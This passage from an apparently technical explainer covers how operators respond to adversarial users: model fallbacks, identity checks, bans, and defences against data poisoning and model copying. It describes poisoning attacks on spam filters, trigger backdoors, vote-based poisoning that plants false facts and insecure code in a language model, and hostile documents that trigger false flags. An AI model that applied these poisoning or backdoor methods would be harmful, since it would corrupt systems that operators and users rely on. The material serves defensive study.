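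According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 passes risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Biology requests that could serve both medicine and weapons go to Opus 5, as do a few kinds of work on building advanced language models. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of passing them to another model. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, lists the model's strongest setting as "max with fallback", so its score measures the combination of models that a customer receives.

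Falling back to a weaker model works when the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. Someone planning a cyberattack then gets only as much help as the weaker model can give. The fallback would not help on our image-sharing website, because the attacker there wants the filter to give a wrong verdict, and a weaker filter makes more mistakes.

Honest users still get an answer. On Opus 5.5, they see a notice that the model has changed and a label showing which model replied. Without these, they may blame a poor answer on their question. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may fail because the same classifier can react again to the original request, which is still in the conversation. If users turn the fallback off, the conversation pauses instead and they can rephrase. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users when it refused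 or downgraded their requests on national security grounds (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Fortune).

Published figures on fallbacks are sparse. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* cites an early figure from Anthropic of fewer than 5 per cent of sessions with Fable 5. Anthropic released that model with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules to permit more harmless requests, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in its own tests. That suggests many of the earlier fallbacks were needless, but neither figure shows what share of flagged requests were harmless. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates"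 for cybersecurity, even though the model can help with routine security tasks.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers stop before any answer begins, but not for requests stopped at the same stage in other categories, including cybersecurity. In the cost model, a free refusal makes a flagged query cheaper than an answered one, so c_flagged equals −c₀ unless the flag has other consequences. Charging for the refusal removes that discount. Honest users then also pay when a classifier stops their requests by mistake, and Anthropic says it chose the categories in which its false positive rates are lowest.

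### Asking for proof of identity

A provider that knows who its users are can permit work that it would otherwise have to block. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, send much the same requests as criminal hackers, so checking a user's identity and employer can help the provider tell them apart.

OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has a basic tier, Blue, and a more restricted tier, Red, which needs its own approval. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended work and ability to improve the defence of computer systems in general, and it admits only adults. Individual applicants need a paid plan, stronger account security, a physical security key and an identity check. The key has to be a separate device, so a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. This makes an approved account harder to steal or share.

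The tiers determine how cautiously a model behaves. On GPT-6 Astra, only members of Red get fewer refusals. Members of Blue get the same safeguards as everyone else and have to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna if they want fewer refusals. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, "Critical", the higher of the two cybersecurity levels it uses. Organisations need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and it accepts requests only from network addresses registered in advance. Even approved users can still meet refusals and fallbacks, because the general safeguards stay in place.

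Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations that do biological research. A virologist whose work the classifiers keep interrupting could regain access to the stronger models through the second program, if their organisation qualifies. The Cyber Verification Program covers Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5, so its verified users still have less access than customers who never trigger the classifier.

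An attacker who passes an identity check gives up anonymity and can't easily return under another identity after a ban. But the check can also wrongly shut out honest users. OpenAI admits that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove Blue access from some individual accounts. It apologised and asked those users to reapply, but didn't guarantee approval. Its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain why it failed.

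Two complaints on OpenAI's user forum illustrate the problem, although nobody has independently confirmed the details. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher seeking permission to work with fewer refusals describes passing the identity check, then repeatedly being told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. The researcher never received the permission and says that support could do nothing, whereas Anthropic's programme had accepted them at once. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes a user with an approved account who lost the same kind of permission on 19 August 2026 and saw the same message.

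### Closing the account

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many owners appeal, and how many appeals succeed. The percentages in the last column are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
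| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The oldest figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the next oldest from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). For late 2025, the number of bans comes from the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the appeal figures come from No AI Lockout, a campaign for locked-out users that quotes Anthropic's data. The newest row comes from the July edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

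Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it reviewed appeals more generously, or that different people appealed.

None of these percentages is a false positive rate. If we count every overturned ban as a mistake, Anthropic wrongly closed at least 42,000 accounts in six months, or 0.4 per cent of those it banned. The true number could be much higher, since about 96 per cent of banned users didn't appeal. Some of them were attackers who opened another account, and others may have been honest people who gave up. Innocent users have more reason to appeal, so we can't assume that 11 per cent of all bans, or 1.2 million, were mistakes. The figures also cover bans of every kind, such as those for opening an account from an unsupported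 country, and don't show how many followed an attempt to fool a classifier.

The harm of a wrong ban depends partly on what the user can still do afterwards. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes an appeal form that banned users reach by logging in, and warns that replies are slower than usual. Banned users can also export their data, although the company may restrict what they receive, depending on the violation. A wrongly banned user may therefore lose the service for weeks but keep most of their past work. A warning before the ban would also help, by giving an honest user time to explain or stop. Anthropic sends such warnings when it believes someone's prompts violate its rules.

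### Getting someone else locked out

The harsher the response, the more an attacker can gain by getting it applied to someone else. Barreno and colleagues raised this possibility in theory, and Bursztein later saw attackers at Google try to get innocent users penalised. Some current rules could be exploited in the same way.

The simplest target is an account that many people share. For example, a company may offer its customers a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models through the company's own account. Unless the company gives each customer a separate identifier, a competitor could deliberately send enough suspicious requests to get the whole company suspended. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the customer responsible, after a human review and warnings. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing then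 have to ask for a review.

A second weakness is that the classifiers scan more than what the user types. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 and Opus 5 also cover files, search results and material from connected services, and the company warns that any of these can trigger a block. Someone who controls a document that another person's model will read could, in principle, cause a false flag. The victim loses some quality in one conversation if the operator responds with a fallback, but could lose the account if the operator counts such flags towards a ban, even though the victim typed nothing suspicious.

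Detectors that share a record across accounts, as Blacklight does, create a milder version of the problem. On our website, a trader could upload copies of a rival's product photographs each morning so that the detector blocks the rival's own uploads. The Cambridge researchers found that sellers of fake accounts route their traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin, so an operator that bans a network address may also cut off honest customers who share it.

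An operator can limit this damage by checking whether the account's owner caused a flag before counting it against the account. Milder responses also help, because getting a rival's picture refused once harms the rival far less than getting them banned.

### The fathers who lost their Google accounts

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful, and he took photographs with his Android phone to track the problem. His wife arranged a video appointment for the next morning, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures in advance. Google's automated tool for finding images of child abuse flagged the photographs, and Google closed his account and reported him to the police. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times told the story in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), calling him Mark.

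Mark asked for a review and explained the medical reason, but Google rejected the request. According to The Independent, he lost his email, contacts, the photographs and videos he had stored with Google, and his telephone service, which Google also provided. Without his old number, he couldn't get into linked accounts with other companies. The police investigated and cleared him. Police also cleared a father in Texas in a similar case, who, according to Newser, never got his account back either.

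Human review didn't correct the mistake. EFF, a digital rights group, writes that Google employees looked through all of Mark's family pictures as well as the one the software had flagged. Google refused to restore his account even after he sent the company the police finding that "no crime" had occurred, and refused again after the New York Times contacted it.

These two cases show how much harm one false flag can do, but not how often such mistakes happen, and neither father was probing a classifier. In the previous section's table, a wrongly closed account counted as 500 refused queries, which would be far too low for Mark's. A missed case of child abuse is also extremely harmful, so Google had good reason to act on a weak signal. But the signal concerned a few photographs, and the response affected his email, his telephone number and his accounts with other companies. Google could have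 blocked and reported the photographs and left the rest of the account in place until the police had finished investigating.

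## Keeping suspect submissions out of training

An operator can also respond to a flag by leaving the suspect submission out of the data used to retrain the classifier. The operator has until the next retraining to decide. When the website retrains its filter every week, the operator can still exclude what an account uploaded on Monday if the account is flagged on Friday.

The 2006 advice to disregard tainted data does not cover how an operator should recognise it. This is difficult because a poisoned submission can be correctly labelled.

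### How correctly labelled spam ruined a spam filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. SpamBayes learns from mail that users have marked as spam or as legitimate. It gives each word w a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

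N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are how many of each contain the word w. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a fixed starting value, then combines the most informative scores into one score for the whole message. It delivers a message that scores up to 0.15, treats one above 0.9 as spam, and marks anything in between as "unsure".

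Rare words are the easiest to corrupt. Suppose a filter's training data consist of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a surveyor's name appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and one of the spam messages. The name's spam score is about 0.05. If somebody sends 100 spam messages that include the name, and the filter trains on them, the score rises to 0.83. A common word that appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages also starts at about 0.05, but training on 100 spam messages that include it raises its score only to 0.13.

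The attackers in this study sent spam that also contained words from ordinary correspondence. The victim correctly marked it as spam, so the attack required no false labels. The researchers assumed that an organisation periodically retrains its filter on the mail everyone receives, and that attackers can write anything in the body of a message but have little control over its headers.

In a "dictionary" attack, the messages contain a very large vocabulary. The filter then blocks so much legitimate mail that users switch it off, and all the spam gets through. An attacker who controlled 1 per cent of 10,000 training messages caused the filter to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. That figure includes messages marked "unsure", which the researchers consider nearly as harmful as messages wrongly marked as spam, because users have to check the "unsure" ones by hand.

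The figure of 1 per cent understates the size of the attack, because the messages were extremely long. In one version, attack messages that made up 2 per cent of the mail contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages together. Limiting the length of training messages would have stopped this version, though Nelson and colleagues think attackers could adjust to such checks.

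A "focused" attack tries to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker only needs to send messages containing words likely to appear in it. The researchers added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and repeated the test for 20 target messages. Attackers who guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target changed its classification 60 per cent of the time.

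The image filter on our website could learn a false association in the same way. If many forbidden pictures have a beach in the background, the filter may start to treat beaches as a warning sign. Checking every label would not prevent this, because moderators would have labeled the pictures correctly.

### Testing the effect of each message

Nelson and colleagues proposed judging a message by what it does to the classifier. They called their method Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Barreno and colleagues developed it further in 2010, using about 1,000 messages that they treated as trustworthy:

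1. Set aside 50 of the trusted messages for calibration. From the rest, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and another 100 for a quiz.
2. Train a small filter on each training set and count how many legitimate and how many spam messages it recognises in the quiz.
3. Add the candidate message to each training set, train again, and count again.
4. Average the changes over the three pairs.
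5. Do the same for every calibration message, to find out how much an ordinary message changes the results.
6. Reject the candidate if either count falls unusually far, meaning more than three standard deviations below the median change for the calibration messages.

Suppose ordinary messages have a median effect of zero on the number of legitimate messages recognised, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the limit is a loss of 1.5 messages. If a candidate changes the three counts by 0, −1 and 0, its average effect is −0.3, and the operator lets the filter learn from it. If it changes them by −8, −6 and −7, the average is −7, and the operator leaves it out. The training sets are deliberately small because one message can have a visible effect among 100 messages but not among a million.

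The first test, in 2008, used even smaller sets. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages recognised by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple threshold separated them. The table shows results from the larger 2010 test, in which attack messages made up 1 per cent of the training data. For focused attacks, the percentages cover only the messages the attacker wanted to block.

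| Attack | Legitimate mail recognised without RONI | Legitimate mail recognised with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary: every possible word | 5% | 95% |
| Dictionary: English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary: common words from online newsgroups | 47% | 95% |
| Focused: half of the target's words guessed | 6% | 19% |
| Focused: all of the target's words guessed | 0% | 21% |

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) drops a message from a spam filter's training data if including it makes the filter less accurate on a set of test messages. RONI rejected every dictionary attack message, but far fewer messages from focused attacks, which target a specific future email. It rejected 7 per cent of these when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target email's words and 25 per cent when the attacker knew them all. RONI can miss focused attacks because the test messages may include nothing like the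 target email.

The method also rejected from training about 3 per cent of legitimate messages and the same share of ordinary spam. When there was no attack, this reduced the share of legitimate mail recognised from 97 to 95 per cent but raised the share of spam recognised from 80 to 87 per cent, which suggests that training on some ordinary messages harms the filter more than it helps.

Training took about 100 times as long, although the researchers hadn't tried to make their program fast. A large neural network would require too much computation. An operator can still run a similar comparison once per retraining instead of once per message. In 2018, Bursztein recommended requiring a new classifier to correctly classify a fixed "golden" set of known attacks and normal content before it goes into service. He also suggested running it alongside the old one, without acting on its decisions,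 and comparing how the two classify the same traffic. These checks can reveal a problem, but they don't identify the submissions that caused it, and they would miss a focused attack for the same reason that RONI does.

### Leaving out accounts and limiting their influence

The rule that takes the least work is to exclude everything from a flagged account. It needs no retraining experiments, and it can remove harmful submissions that look ordinary on their own. But the flag may have nothing to do with poisoning. Searching for an adversarial example involves sending many similar pictures, while a poisoner may only upload and label pictures like any other user. The poisoner can also spread the work over Sybil accounts that are never flagged.

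When the flag is wrong, the website loses all of that user's data. The filter would then learn nothing from honest users whose work resembles an attack, who are the users it misclassifies most often.

Operators can cap each user's influence without flagging any submissions as suspect. Bursztein advised them to ensure that a small group of users or network addresses can't supply a large part of the training data. They can limit the number of examples they accept from each user, or give less weight to each additional one. He also warned against giving too much weight to the mistakes that users report.

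Suppose our website trains its filter on 100,000 labelled pictures a week. Without a cap, one busy account could supply 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent. If the website trains on at most ten from each account, an attacker needs 100 accounts to supply as many. At the average prices for phone verification given earlier, the codes for those accounts would cost $26 in the United States and $493 in Japan. A cap therefore makes poisoning more expensive but doesn't prevent it. It also treats nobody unfairly, since a photographer with 1,000 wedding pictures can still upload them all, even though the filter trains on only ten.

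### Removing outliers, with a guarantee

Another common defence is data sanitisation, which removes training examples that look unusual. The reasoning is that poison resembling the clean data can't change the classifier much, so an attacker has to submit something different. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage an attacker could still do.

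One filter represents each example as a list of numbers and calculates the average of each of the two classes, known as its centroid. It discards any example that is too far from the centroid of its own class. It also discards any example that is too far from that centroid along the line joining the two centroids, since movement in that direction matters most for telling the classes apart.

To find the worst case, let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the penalty that training assigns to a model θ for its answer on example x with label y. Let C(θ) be the average penalty on the clean data, and let F contain every example that the filter would accept. The attacker adds ε poisoned examples for each clean one, and training produces the model θ̂. Then for any other model θ,

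C(θ̂) ≤ C(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y),

where the maximum is over all examples in F. The argument takes three steps. Training chooses the model with the lowest total penalty on the clean and poisoned data together, so the total for θ̂ is no higher than the total for θ. On θ, each poisoned example adds at most the largest penalty that the filter allows. And since penalties are never negative, the clean part of θ̂'s total can't exceed the whole.

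For example, a model might have an average penalty of 0.03 on clean data and at most 0.2 on any example that passes the filter. With three poisoned examples for every ten clean ones, the final model's average penalty on clean data can't exceed 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. The researchers used a penalty of at least 1 for every wrong answer, so the error rate on that data can't exceed 9 per cent. This limit holds for every possible attack, and the researchers searched for the model that makes it lowest.

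They first tested an ideal filter that knows the true centroids. They certified that 30 per cent poison could raise the error rate to no more than 7 per cent on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and no more than 10 per cent on images of dogs and fish. The strongest attack they could find reached 4 per cent. Text was much harder to protect. With only 3 per cent poison, an attack on a classifier of film reviews raised its error rate from 12 to 23 per cent despite the ideal filter. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker can alter examples in many ways without moving them far from the centroid.

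A real operator has to calculate the centroids from data that may already contain poison. The image classifiers remained safe with up to 5 per cent poison. At 30 per cent, the poison moved the centroids themselves, so the filter accepted examples it should have removed. The error rate on the handwritten digits rose from 1 to 40 per cent.

The certificate also holds only if the clean training data is representative of future data and the filter removes little that matters from it. The mathematics covers simple classifiers but not neural networks. Calculating the limit requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to compare defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

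### Poison that looks normal

The same researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, soon found that outlier filters could fail even when attackers controlled little of the data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tested five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of every class. Two used distances from the centroids, as before. The third removed examples that the trained model fitted badly, the fourth those that departed from the main patterns in the data, and the fifth those far from their nearest neighbours.

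The existing attacks tested all failed against these filters. Three new attacks took the filters into account. With 3 per cent poisoned data, the error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3 to 24 per cent and that of the film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent, in each case with the most effective filter in place.

Filters based on neighbours failed because poisoned examples can be neighbours of one another, so a small, tight group passes even if it is far from everything else. Filters based on centroids are harder for a group to evade, but their limits are predictable, and an attacker can search within them for the most harmful examples. Removing examples that the model fits badly doesn't help much either, because the poisoned model may fit the poison well. Outlier detection suits errors that arise independently, such as those from a faulty camera, but attackers can coordinate their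 submissions.

Koh and colleagues assumed that attackers knew the clean training data, the training method and the test examples. A stranger who uploads pictures to our website knows much less. The first of the new attacks hardly affected the classification of handwritten digits, but it raised the error rate on dogs and fish from 1 to 8 per cent. These results suggest that outlier removal is a useful obstacle for data with few dimensions and well-separated classes, but a poor one for text.

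Later researchers repeated the criticism. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal "brittle" because its criteria for outliers come from the same data it filters, which may be poisoned. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) objects to the assumption that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones.

### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

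*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) claims a stronger guarantee for one kind of attack, the trigger attack. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a small coloured square, to a few training images and gives them a chosen label. The trained classifier works normally except on images containing the pattern, to which it assigns that label.

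Their test compares a dataset known to be clean with a suspect one. For each label a picture could have, it calculates a p-value from each dataset. The p-value is roughly the share of examples in that dataset that fit their own labels no better than the picture fits the label being tested. A low p-value means the label is implausible. The test flags the picture if no single label is plausible under both datasets.

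Suppose a forbidden picture carries a trigger that makes the filter allow it. The clean data give "forbidden" a p-value of 0.80 and "allowed" 0.02, while the poisoned data give them 0.03 and 0.90. The lower value is 0.03 for "forbidden" and 0.02 for "allowed". Neither exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the test flags the picture. If both datasets were clean and independent, the test would flag a picture with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − 0.05)², or just under 10 per cent.

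The proof is less surprising than it sounds because it relies heavily on the definition of an effective attack. Esfandiari and colleagues count an attack as effective on a picture only if the attacker's label is implausible given the clean data and is the only plausible label given the poisoned data. The two datasets therefore have no plausible label in common for that picture. The definition excludes attacks that change the classifier's output but leave the right label plausible.

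The test did well in experiments, however. On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, it missed 1.2 per cent of pictures with a trigger and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of clean ones. The researchers also tried a subtler attack, Witches' Brew, which slightly changes some training images so that the classifier misclassifies one chosen, unaltered picture. The test missed 9 per cent of these cases and had a false positive rate of 3 per cent.

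The method has two limits for an operator who trains a model on what users submit. It needs some data known to be clean, and the researchers don't know how much. Its formal guarantee covers attackers who alter items already in a dataset but not those who add new ones, as people do when they upload pictures to a website.

### What exclusion throws away

All these filters flag unfamiliar data as suspicious, including the new examples a classifier most needs to learn from. Suppose a new kind of forbidden picture appears on our website and moderators label it correctly. It differs from earlier forbidden pictures, so a filter based on centroids may discard it. A filter that removes whatever the current model fits badly is even more likely to discard it, because those examples include the ones the model misclassifies. The classifier would then keep allowing the new pictures, however many the moderators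 labelled.

Barreno and colleagues noticed this problem with RONI. When a user correctly marks a new type of spam, it may resemble legitimate mail more closely than it resembles older spam. Training on it can cause errors in a quiz of older messages, so RONI may reject it. They wrote that the effect was hard to measure and might not matter in practice. It would matter most just after attackers changed their methods.

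Excluding flagged submissions also harms honest users with unusual habits. Kim and colleagues removed a moderation filter's bias against several dialects of English by training it on equal amounts of each. An operator that excluded every text the biased filter had flagged would lose much of the data that could correct the bias. The next round of training would include fewer examples of these dialects, and the filter would probably flag their speakers again. Wrongly flagging a single picture or message does little harm, but the harm can accumulate over many rounds.

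The loss from poisoning is also easier to detect than the loss from exclusion. An operator can see that poisoning has damaged a classifier when its error rate rises on a trusted test set. If exclusion has kept a new attack out of the training data, the test set may not contain that attack either, in which case the classifier's score won't fall.

### Learning from flagged submissions

The opposite policy is to collect flagged submissions for training. The operator quarantines them, has someone trustworthy label them, and then trains the classifier on them. Flags are useful here even if most are wrong. In the earlier example with 1,090 flagged queries, a moderator who reviewed them all would find 90 attacks and 1,000 harmless queries that had confused the detector, and the classifier could learn from both.

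*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a fast version of this policy on jailbreaks of language models. The researchers took one observed example of each jailbreaking strategy, had a language model write many similar ones, and trained a prompt classifier on them. An operator who had excluded the observed examples as suspect could not have trained the classifier this way. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks of the observed kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of a second set, which differed more from the examples, by a factor of more than 15.

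Anthropic trained its 2025 classifiers mainly on data that a language model wrote from a list of rules. Outsiders can't poison such data through their submissions, but developers can include an attack only after they have thought of it or seen it used. Generating new examples from observed attacks combines synthetic data with real submissions, but it multiplies the influence of each submission. If a reviewer misunderstands what makes one jailbreak work, the model may produce thousands of examples with the same misleading feature.

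### Poisoning the quarantine

An attacker who knows that an operator learns from flagged material can try to get flagged. Nelson and colleagues describe an early case from network security involving Autograph, a system that derived blocking rules from the traffic of computers that behaved suspiciously. Chung and Mok showed in 2006 that an attacker could first behave suspiciously and then send traffic that resembled legitimate use, so that Autograph's rules would also block legitimate traffic.

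The system had used its suspicion of the sender to label everything the sender did. Our website would make the same mistake if it used every upload from a flagged account as an example of what its filter should block. A trader could get a throwaway account flagged and use it to upload pictures like a rival's product photographs. Excluding those uploads from training would be much safer than learning from them without review.

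Review doesn't remove the danger completely. Newsome, Karp and Song, also in 2006, studied attacks on Polygraph, which learned to recognise malicious programs that change their appearance as they spread. In one attack, the attacker adds features found in harmless traffic to real malicious samples. Each sample's label is correct, but the learner associates the harmless features with the attack and blocks traffic that contains them. Nelson and colleagues note that Newsome, Karp and Song didn't test this attack on a real system. A similar idea later worked in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

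A reviewer helps the learner more by marking which part of a submission is harmful than by only labeling the whole. Barreno and colleagues recommend making sure that a classifier relies on features connected with the attack itself. They cite a study of a well-known 1999 network dataset, in which a detector could tell normal traffic from intrusions by accidental differences between them. A detector trained on those differences would have learned nothing about intrusions. Operators can also reduce the risk of relying on accidental differences by adding harmless examples that share the background features. If the forbidden pictures in quarantine all show beaches, the next training set needs plenty of ordinary beach photographs.

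### False reports and votes

Users also influence classifiers by reporting content and appealing verdicts. Attackers can use false reports to get spam through, as they tried with Gmail, or to harm honest people. Bursztein describes how members of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's app. He also describes a black market post about using Google to get rid of a competitor.

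He advises operators never to connect such feedback directly to a penalty, but to first judge whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. The same rule makes sense for training. A hundred reports against one picture may come from a hundred offended users or from one person with Sybil accounts. The website can therefore use reports to decide which pictures a moderator should see first, and train only on the moderator's verdict. If moderators can't keep up, the operator has to either let the model learn more slowly or train on unverified reports.

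Language model developers face this choice with users' votes on answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that in experiments, a single user could permanently change a model's behaviour using only prompts and votes. After training on the votes, the model was more likely to give the answers the attacker had favoured, even to people who had sent it no malicious prompt. The researchers used this to insert false facts and make the model write code with security flaws.

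Limiting the votes accepted from each user would make it harder for an attacker to plant a false fact in the model, at least until the attacker bought more accounts. A fixed test before release is less promising, because a false fact about an obscure subject doesn't change the model's answers about anything else. The developer would notice it only if the test happened to ask about that subject.

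## False predictions against model copying

In model extraction, an attacker copies a classifier by training a new model on its answers, so the operator, rather than the attacker, can poison the training data. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested misleading attackers with false answers, and other researchers have since worked out how to do this against model extraction.

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) gives the example of a service that recognises dog breeds. A copier who has no large collection of dog pictures can send it pictures of cats. The service returns a probability for each breed, and the copier trains a network to return the same probabilities for the same pictures. No breed is correct for a cat, but the answers still reveal how the service responds to ears, fur and colouring. Copies trained on such unrelated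 pictures, or on altered versions of a few genuine ones, have reached up to 99 per cent of the original's accuracy.

A copy trained on false answers learns false rules, although a few scattered errors do little harm. Suppose a service labels 70 of 100 similar pictures correctly and spreads the other 30 evenly over ten wrong classes. The correct label still outnumbers each wrong one by 70 to 3, so the copy will probably learn the correct label. False answers have to be frequent or wrong in the same way to spoil a copy.

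### Recognising a copier

An operator can recognise many of a copier's queries because they don't look like normal traffic. A classifier usually gives one class a high probability when a picture resembles its training data, and spreads the probability more evenly when it doesn't. Kariyappa and Qureshi confirmed this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the largest probability was mostly high for ordinary test pictures and lower for the queries of two known copying attacks. A stateless detector can therefore flag any query whose largest probability is below a threshold τ.

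Other detectors examine an account's queries together. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. A program that generates queries by altering earlier ones in fixed steps produces too many similar distances, which a standard statistical test can detect. *SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) uses a similarity encoder, like the 2019 detector by Chen and colleagues. It counts the pairs of very similar queries in an account, and the operator closes the account when there are too many.

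Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy, a method from 2025, works without near-copies. It records the average and spread of the values that each class's normal pictures produce in the classifier's inner layers, then measures how far an account's recent queries differ from these. A normal account might send one odd picture by chance, but it is unlikely to send a long run of them.

Kariyappa and Qureshi object that detectors like PRADA must store past queries. Such detectors also miss copiers who split their queries among accounts or send unrelated pictures. Kariyappa and Qureshi were promoting a rival method, but Feng and colleagues later supported their point about accounts by showing how cheaply attackers can spread queries across them.

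### A second model trained to be wrong

The rival method, Adaptive Misinformation, combines the stateless detector with spoofing. The developers first train the classifier, f, on unrelated pictures as well as the normal ones, and train it to give every class the same probability on the unrelated pictures. This makes a low top probability a better sign of an unusual query.

They then train a second network, f̂, to be wrong. If f̂_y(x) is the probability that this network gives to the correct class y of a picture x, training minimises

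−log(1 − f̂_y(x))

This penalty is 2.3 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 90 per cent and only 0.05 when it gives it 5 per cent, so the network learns to assign more probability to the other classes.

When a query arrives, the system finds the largest probability in f(x), here called m, and mixes the answers of the two networks:

answer = (1 − w)·f(x) + w·f̂(x), with w = 1 / (1 + e^(k(m − τ)))

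The weight w is one half when m equals τ and rises towards 1 as m falls below τ. The constant k controls how steeply w rises.

Suppose our website's filter sorts pictures into harmless, explicit and violent, with τ = 0.6 and k = 10. A copier sends an unusual picture, and the filter's largest probability, m, is 0.5. Then k(m − τ) = −1, and w = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

| | Harmless | Explicit | Violent |
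|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, f(x) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Second network, f̂(x) | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Answer the copier receives | 17% | 19% | 64% |

The copier records "violent" for a picture that the filter rated most likely harmless. Kariyappa and Qureshi set k to 1,000, which turns the gradual change into something close to a switch. With that value the copier would receive the second network's answer almost unmixed, while a customer whose beach photograph scored 0.97 would receive the true one. Raising τ deceives more copiers and more honest users. (The paper's text describes this effect the wrong way round, but its formula is clear.)

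The researchers tested the method on four image classifiers. In their main attack, the copier sent up to 50,000 pictures from a different collection and trained a copy with the same design as the original. According to the paper's summary, the method reduced the copy's accuracy by up to 40 per cent and reduced accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5 per cent.

Its most striking result came with a much larger loss of accuracy for honest users. On Flowers-17, a collection of photographs of 17 kinds of flower, the copy's accuracy was only 14.3 per cent, but the defence lowered the service's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.1 per cent, so honest users would get about nine wrong answers in every hundred instead of two.

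### Changing every answer within a limit

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) describes a defence that alters the answer to every query, without trying to detect copiers. The operator limits how far the returned probabilities may differ from the true ones. Training on an answer moves the copy's parameters in some direction. Within the limit, the defence searches for the false answer that would move them in the direction most different from that of the true answer. The operator can't see the copier's network, so it calculates these directions on a substitute network.

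Kariyappa and Qureshi compared Prediction Poisoning with their own defence at settings that reduced accuracy equally for honest users. On Flowers-17, when the service's accuracy was 91.1 per cent, the copy's was 63.6 per cent under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3 per cent under their defence. When they allowed larger changes to the predictions, the service's accuracy fell to zero while the copy's stayed near 50 per cent on both flowers and handwritten digits.

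They explain this by saying that the false answers are closely related to the true ones. For example, if the correct class regularly comes a near second, a copy can still learn from the probabilities even though the top label is wrong. The two defenses' results were closer against the attack that generates its own pictures. When that attack used only the labels, Adaptive Misinformation did about as well as Prediction Poisoning or slightly better.

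Prediction Poisoning is also slow, because it needs several extra calculations on a network for each answer. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) offers a faster method, gradient redirection, in which the operator chooses a direction and alters the answers so that training on them pushes the copy that way. The push from an answer is the sum of a separate push for each class, weighted by the returned probabilities. The operator scores each class by how far its push goes in the chosen direction, then makes the best false answer within the limit by moving probability from the lowest-scoring classes to the highest-scoring one.

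Suppose the true answer is 70 per cent harmless, 20 per cent explicit and 10 per cent violent, and the scores are −2, 1 and 3. The total push in the chosen direction is

0.7 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.9

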